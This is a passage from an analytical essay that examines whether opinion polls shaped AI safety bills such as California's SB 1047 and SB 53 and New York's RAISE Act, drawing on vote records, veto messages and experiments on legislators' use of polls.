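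Wiener gave up less on enforcement, where the public's preference was more lopsided, than on the division. Two provisions are far too few to tell whether the poll influenced him or the match was a coincidence, and ordinary bargaining would produce the same result. Enforcement before harm was central to the bill's purpose, while the attorney general could enforce the bill without the division. Wiener therefore had reason to protect early enforcement and trade away the division even if he had never seen the poll.

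He may also have thought the poll was poor evidence. The questions, as AIPI paraphrased them, made the stricter choice sound better, and many respondents had presumably never heard of the division before the survey. Net support also hadn't fallen noticeably by the time of the joint poll, which came after the division was dropped. A legislator could reasonably take broad support for safety rules into account while giving very little weight to a preference about an obscure state agency.

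The 2025 changes to SB 53 are more revealing because staff recorded the reason for them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to redefine which companies the bill covered.

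Several of these changes resemble requests that the Chamber and its allies made in a July letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. The groups said the bill should not extend the definition of "employee" to contractors, and by September the bill no longer protected contractors. They warned against giving the attorney general "unfettered or unchecked authority" over the law's scope, and lawmakers removed that authority too. The groups also wanted the bill to cover risky models from small developers as well as large ones, but lawmakers instead raised the revenue threshold. In September the groups were still asking for 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine.

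AIPI had asked about contractors a year earlier and in connection with a different bill, so its 69% did not measure opinion on SB 53. But it was the closest published measure of Californians' views on the issue, and lawmakers decided against the majority. The business groups did not cite polls either in the quoted parts of their 2025 letters, although the Chamber had circulated one the year before. They relied on Newsom's veto message and his expert working group's report, which were more likely to persuade a legislature that needed his signature.

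### The votes on SB 1047

Senate opposition to SB 1047 grew over the summer of 2024, while support in AIPI's polls rose from 59% to 70%. If legislators had been following the published polls, support in the Senate should have grown too. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records that the Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, with seven of its 40 members not voting. The Senate voted 30–9 for the final version on 29 August.

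Binder's poll could not have influenced the May vote, because Binder was still conducting interviews. The vote also came before most of the industry's campaign. Playbook reported in June that the bill had passed the Senate without major resistance and that online attacks on it grew sharply afterwards. The change between the two votes therefore fits the rise of organised opposition better than it fits the polls.

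However, yes votes fell by only two. If the same 40 people held the seats for both votes, the number who did not vote fell from seven to one, so most of the increase in opposition could have come from senators who had not voted in May. The August vote was also on a different text. The increase therefore does not show that eight senators had seen the polls and defied them.

The Assembly's 48–16 vote for the bill on 28 August was consistent with AIPI's results, but it is weak evidence that members relied on them. Two Assembly committees had already approved the bill, 8–0 in June and 9–1 on 2 July, a week before AIPI's first survey on it. Many members were probably going to vote for the bill anyway. AIPI's early August survey also found 57% support among Republican voters, yet LegiScan lists four Democrats and no Republicans as the bill's legislative sponsors.

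### Percentages used to persuade

Supporters of SB 1047 used the polls freely outside the committee analyses. In June 2024, Y Combinator organised a letter from startup founders to the chairs of the Assembly's privacy committee, which had approved the bill three days earlier, and its judiciary committee, which was about to hear it. Playbook reported on the letter on 21 June and added that the bill's proponents claimed to have the public on their side, citing Binder's 77%. In the same edition, Wiener himself instead argued that the founders had misread the bill, because it affected only the largest models.

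Wiener's office did use polls later, claiming in a press release after a floor vote that polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" for SB 1047 and that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support it. This is the clearest case of a lawmaker's office presenting the polls as evidence, but the claim overstated the results. "Overwhelming" fits the sponsors' one-sided polls better than AIPI's, and AIPI had probably interviewed only around 100 tech workers, too few to show that they differed from other Californians. The release also came too late to inform that vote.

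The sponsors described public support more cautiously after the veto. In the release on the floor vote, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had said that the "vast majority" of Californians supported "this bill". In a later release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that the vast majority wanted their leaders to prioritise AI safety. Her claim was easier to defend because it did not depend on voters knowing what SB 1047 contained. She blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry", which implies she thought lobbying had outweighed public support.

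In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener did not cite polls when he urged Newsom to sign SB 53. He had lost the 2024 debate despite several favourable polls. His 2025 press release instead quotes eight supporters, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and several technology company founders and executives. It also uses evidence that Newsom had commissioned, and presents the bill as the work of the governor's own experts.

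In New York, a form letter for supporters to send to Governor Hochul cited Beacon Research's finding that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act's goals, right after a sentence about the act's bipartisan support in the legislature. The act's two authors did not use the figure in their own appeals. Beacon's result had been public for three days when the Senate passed the act, but Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, instead compared the act to seatbelts and airbags and cited the International AI Safety Report. He said that New Yorkers wanted technology to make their lives better without endangering them, but cited no poll to support this.

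Five months later, in *Another Voice*, Bores and Spence (2025) urged Hochul to sign the act. Bores was its author in the Assembly, and Wayne Spence led a union of public employees. They likened the act to building codes and inspections for asbestos and lead, and did not cite the 84% either. The article was short, and they may have thought a comparison with asbestos would persuade her better than a number. But even a politician with a very favourable poll did not always think it worth mentioning to the governor.

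The New York State Senate also invites public opinion on the RAISE Act through the bill's page on its website, where visitors can answer "Do you support this bill?" with "Aye" or "Nay". Anyone who cares enough to visit can answer, so the result would be a much worse measure of public opinion than any of the commissioned polls. However, the page provides the full text of the bill, which none of the pollsters gave respondents.

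### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill despite several polls aimed at him, including one from AIPI that found voters would blame him for a catastrophe and one from YouGov that found 80% wanted him to sign.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted most of Newsom's reasoning against the bill. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether anyone was using it in a risky setting. None of these reasons concerned what voters wanted. Newsom mentioned the public several times, but as people the state had to protect and who might get a "false sense of security" from the bill.

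Governor Newsom argued that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he wanted an analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. This standard sensibly excludes opinion polls on technical questions, because voters cannot tell a governor what a model will be able to do in two years. But the decision also depended on how much cost and delay people would accept to reduce a small chance of disaster, and a well-made poll could have helped him judge that.

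The polls were also poorly suited to answering Newsom's main objection. As far as the published questions show, no pollster asked voters whether the state should regulate AI models by size or by how people use them. The joint poll came closest, with an argument that legislation should deal with current harms. A voter could support SB 1047 and still agree with Newsom that a better law would also cover small, dangerous models. Newsom could therefore accept that about 60% of Californians supported the bill and still have the same reasons for vetoing it.

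In one sentence of the message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, which is close to the position that 69% of AIPI's respondents had taken in August. But the argument was already familiar in Sacramento, so Newsom could have made it without the poll. In June, staff of the California Legislature had quoted a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, as warning that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean acting too late.

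He may still have chosen that sentence, and announced a group of experts, because he knew a plain refusal would be unpopular. If so, favourable polls could have contributed to SB 53 even though they didn't save SB 1047. This is plausible, but his stated reasons neither support it nor rule it out.

### Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act

Hochul's changes are harder to interpret because the statute doesn't record why she asked for each amendment, so they can only be compared with what voters apparently supported. She removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation. Both changes made the act more lenient, whereas a governor responding to 84% support might have made it stricter.

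The new text was closer to California's SB 53, whose main duties also start at $500 million in annual revenue and whose maximum fine is $1 million. However, Hochul kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

Hochul did not simply overrule the 84%, because the version of the act that she agreed with lawmakers does roughly what supporters had said the original would do. When Shelter, Beacon's head, described the act in his article on the poll, he did not mention a ban or the size of the fines. Supporters made the act sound even milder in their form letter, telling Hochul that it "simply" required large developers to publish and follow safety protocols and to report major incidents. A governor who wanted to remove the ban could have cited that summary in support.

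A vague, flattering poll question produces a high percentage, but supporters can't use it to defend any particular provision in negotiations. If Beacon had asked whether New York should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, supporters could have cited the result to argue against removing the ban, though the figure would perhaps have been below 84%.

### How a poll could matter without being mentioned

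Politicians seldom admit to following polls. A senator who voted for a bill because it was popular may say instead that it will prevent a disaster, which sounds more principled. Legislative aides also read newsletters, and on the morning of the Assembly vote Politico reported that both sides were using polls to influence members. Interest groups and politicians can also commission polls that may never be made public.

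A poll can also affect a bill by preventing amendments or votes against it. Without AIPI's results, Wiener might have conceded more in August, or a few more Assembly members might have voted no. Neither effect would be visible in the bill's text or the vote count.

The Chamber's poll may have worked without convincing legislators that Californians opposed SB 1047. A member who read that support was 70% in one poll and 28% in another could have decided that such polls were worthless and ignored both. That would have helped the Chamber, since the other published results favoured the bill, and it would explain why lawmakers said so little about any of them. But members might have ignored the favourable polls even if the Chamber had never commissioned its own, so their silence is not evidence that the poll had this effect.

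Comparing polls with votes cannot show whether legislators treated the polls as evidence. A legislator may vote with the majority of poll respondents out of personal conviction, or against them after seriously considering their view and finding other reasons stronger. To isolate a poll's effect, researchers have to show it to some legislators and withhold it from others at random.

### Experiments on legislators

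*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports an experiment that Daniel Butler and David Nickerson ran in New Mexico. They surveyed 10,690 people about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinions than the ones who received no results. Because the legislators were chosen at random, their prior beliefs cannot easily explain the difference.

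The experiment shows that polls can change votes, but its conditions were unusually favorable. Butler and Nickerson were political scientists, not campaigners for the proposals, and they told each legislator what that legislator's own voters thought. The proposals also concerned spending, which most people understand more easily than a duty to write a safety protocol for an AI model.

The California polls were statewide, and an Assembly member who doubted that a statewide result held in their own district could not have checked it with AIPI's data. An AIPI survey of 1,000 people, spread evenly over California's 80 Assembly districts, would include 12 or 13 people in each, for a margin of error of about ±28 points even before weighting. In New Mexico, 10,690 responses across 70 House districts come to about 153 per district, which gives a margin of roughly ±8 points.

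Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter got more discouraging results when they tried to inform legislators on a larger scale. In two field experiments, reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), they invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, despite repeated efforts to reach them, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

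If California's 120 legislators had looked at the SB 1047 polls at the same rate as lawmakers looked at the dashboard, about 13 would have seen the results. This is only an illustration. The real number may have been higher, because a figure in a political newsletter is easier to find than a dashboard, and lobbyists were bringing these polls to members while the bill was being fought over. Still, the low figure is a reason not to assume that lawmakers take in a poll result just because an advocacy group published it, and it makes Sacramento lawmakers' silence about the polls less surprising.

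The two studies are compatible because Butler and Nickerson measured votes on a decision that legislators were about to make, while Kalla and Porter mainly measured whether legislators looked at general information and learned from it. A poll is probably most likely to influence legislators when it is local and credible and reaches them just before a vote. The polls on SB 1047 were usually well timed, but they were not local, and most came from groups with a known position on the bill.

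Legislators who ignore polls still form impressions of what voters want, and those impressions can be badly wrong. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state politicians to estimate opinion in their districts on nine issues. In 2014, politicians of both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies, Republicans more than Democrats. Broockman and Skovron suggest that this may be partly because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators.

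AI was not one of the nine issues, and the survey is more than a decade old, so it cannot show that California legislators misjudged opinion on SB 1047. But the same explanation could apply. During the summer of 2024, members heard from founders, investors and trade associations who had read the bill and felt strongly about it, while the typical supporter in a poll had learned of it just before answering and was unlikely to write a letter. A legislator who judged opinion by the letters could easily have thought the bill less popular than it was. One who relied on the sponsors' polls would have overestimated its committed support by counting people who only liked a short description.
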